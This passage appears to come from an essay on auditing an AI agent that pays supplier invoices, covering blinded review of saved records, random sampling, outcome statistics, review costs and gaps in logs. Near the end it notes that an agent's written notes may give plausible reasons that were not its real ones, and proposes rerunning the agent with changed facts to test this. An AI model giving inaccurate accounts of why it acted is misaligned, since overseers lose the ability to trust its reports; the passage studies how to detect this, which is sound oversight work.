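The saved record should contain the e-mail, the supplier's file, the payment history, the agent's notes and any risk estimate it made. It should also show how busy the accounts manager was. The system should save all this automatically at the time of the decision, so that nobody who knows the outcome chooses what to include. Such records may also help people. In memory experiments, people who could see the notes they had made before an event showed less hindsight bias when recalling their predictions.

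Random selection also makes blinding more effective. If the company reviews only losses, every reviewer knows that the payment went wrong. Most payments in a random sample will have ended well, and being selected reveals nothing about the outcome. The company can review a larger share of large invoices, because their size was known beforehand, as long as it allows for this when calculating averages.

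The reviewer should not see whether the agent paid or asked until after writing down estimates of the chance that the new details are false, the cost of a call and the cost of a wrong payment. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested something similar for trials in which the defendant had chosen between two risky options. Most people probably can't tell a 0.8% risk from a 1.2% risk, so it would be reasonable to accept either decision when the risk is close to the threshold.

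Suppose the reviewer estimates a 3% risk for one $2,000 payment and a 0.2% risk for another, and the threshold for asking is 1% for both. The company then reveals that the agent made both payments without asking, and that the first reached the supplier but the second went to a thief. The agent should have asked about the first payment, which was a near miss. Its decision about the second was sound despite the theft.

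Revealing the outcome is still useful because it may expose a false entry in the record, such as a check the agent never made. If it does, the reviewer should change the grade and note why. Keeping both grades lets the company see how often outcomes change its reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

The company can also check its reviewers by combining outcomes. Suppose the reviewers estimated a theft risk of about 0.5% for each of 400 payments, which implies two thefts. If eight payments were stolen, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason, because a 0.5% risk would produce eight or more thefts in only about one in 900 groups of that size. The real risk is probably closer to 2%, so the agent should call about similar payments in future. If only four were stolen, chance could easily explain it, and the company should wait for more evidence. The count must include payments that nobody reviewed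 closely, or the most memorable losses will distort it again.

### Costs and gaps in the record

Reviewing a decision can cost more than asking would have. If each review takes $40 of staff time, reviewing 1,000 small payments costs $40,000, twice as much as phoning about all of them. Reviewing a sample of 50 costs $2,000, a modest sum if it can identify the careless agent described earlier, whose payments cost $80,000 more per 1,000 than calling every time. Fifty of that agent's payments would include only two or three thefts on average, but a reviewer who can recognize a 5% risk may find the fault in nearly every file.

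Incomplete logs are harder to deal with because a blinded reviewer may assume that the missing part was harmless, while someone who knows about a theft may assume the worst. The company should let reviewers answer that they cannot judge, and count how often they give that answer. If gaps are more common before losses than before successful payments, the company has reason to investigate the agent or its logging, but this pattern does not show that any particular decision was careless.

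An agent's notes may not give its real reasons for acting, because a language model can write a sensible explanation for a choice it would have made without that reason. The company can test a stated reason by running the same agent again on the saved record with one fact changed, which is rarely possible with people. If the agent wrote that it paid an invoice because the amount was small, it should become more cautious when the amount is fifty times larger. If its choice never changes, the amount was probably not the reason. The test requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same tool results. It should also include several runs, because a model can choose differently even when nothing has changed.

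An agent may miss a warning sign because it never looked for one. If it did not open the supplier's file, its log may contain nothing suspicious, and a reviewer who reads only what the agent read will approve the payment. The record therefore has to include what the agent could easily have looked up, as it stood at the time. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, for example, the approval was wrong because of a change notice that the assistant could have found by reading further.

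The reviewer should then judge the search separately from the payment. Before learning the outcome, they should write down which files a careful agent would have opened and roughly how much work that would have taken. A reviewer who already knows about a theft can easily name the one file that contained the clue and forget the hundred others that the agent would have had no more reason to open.
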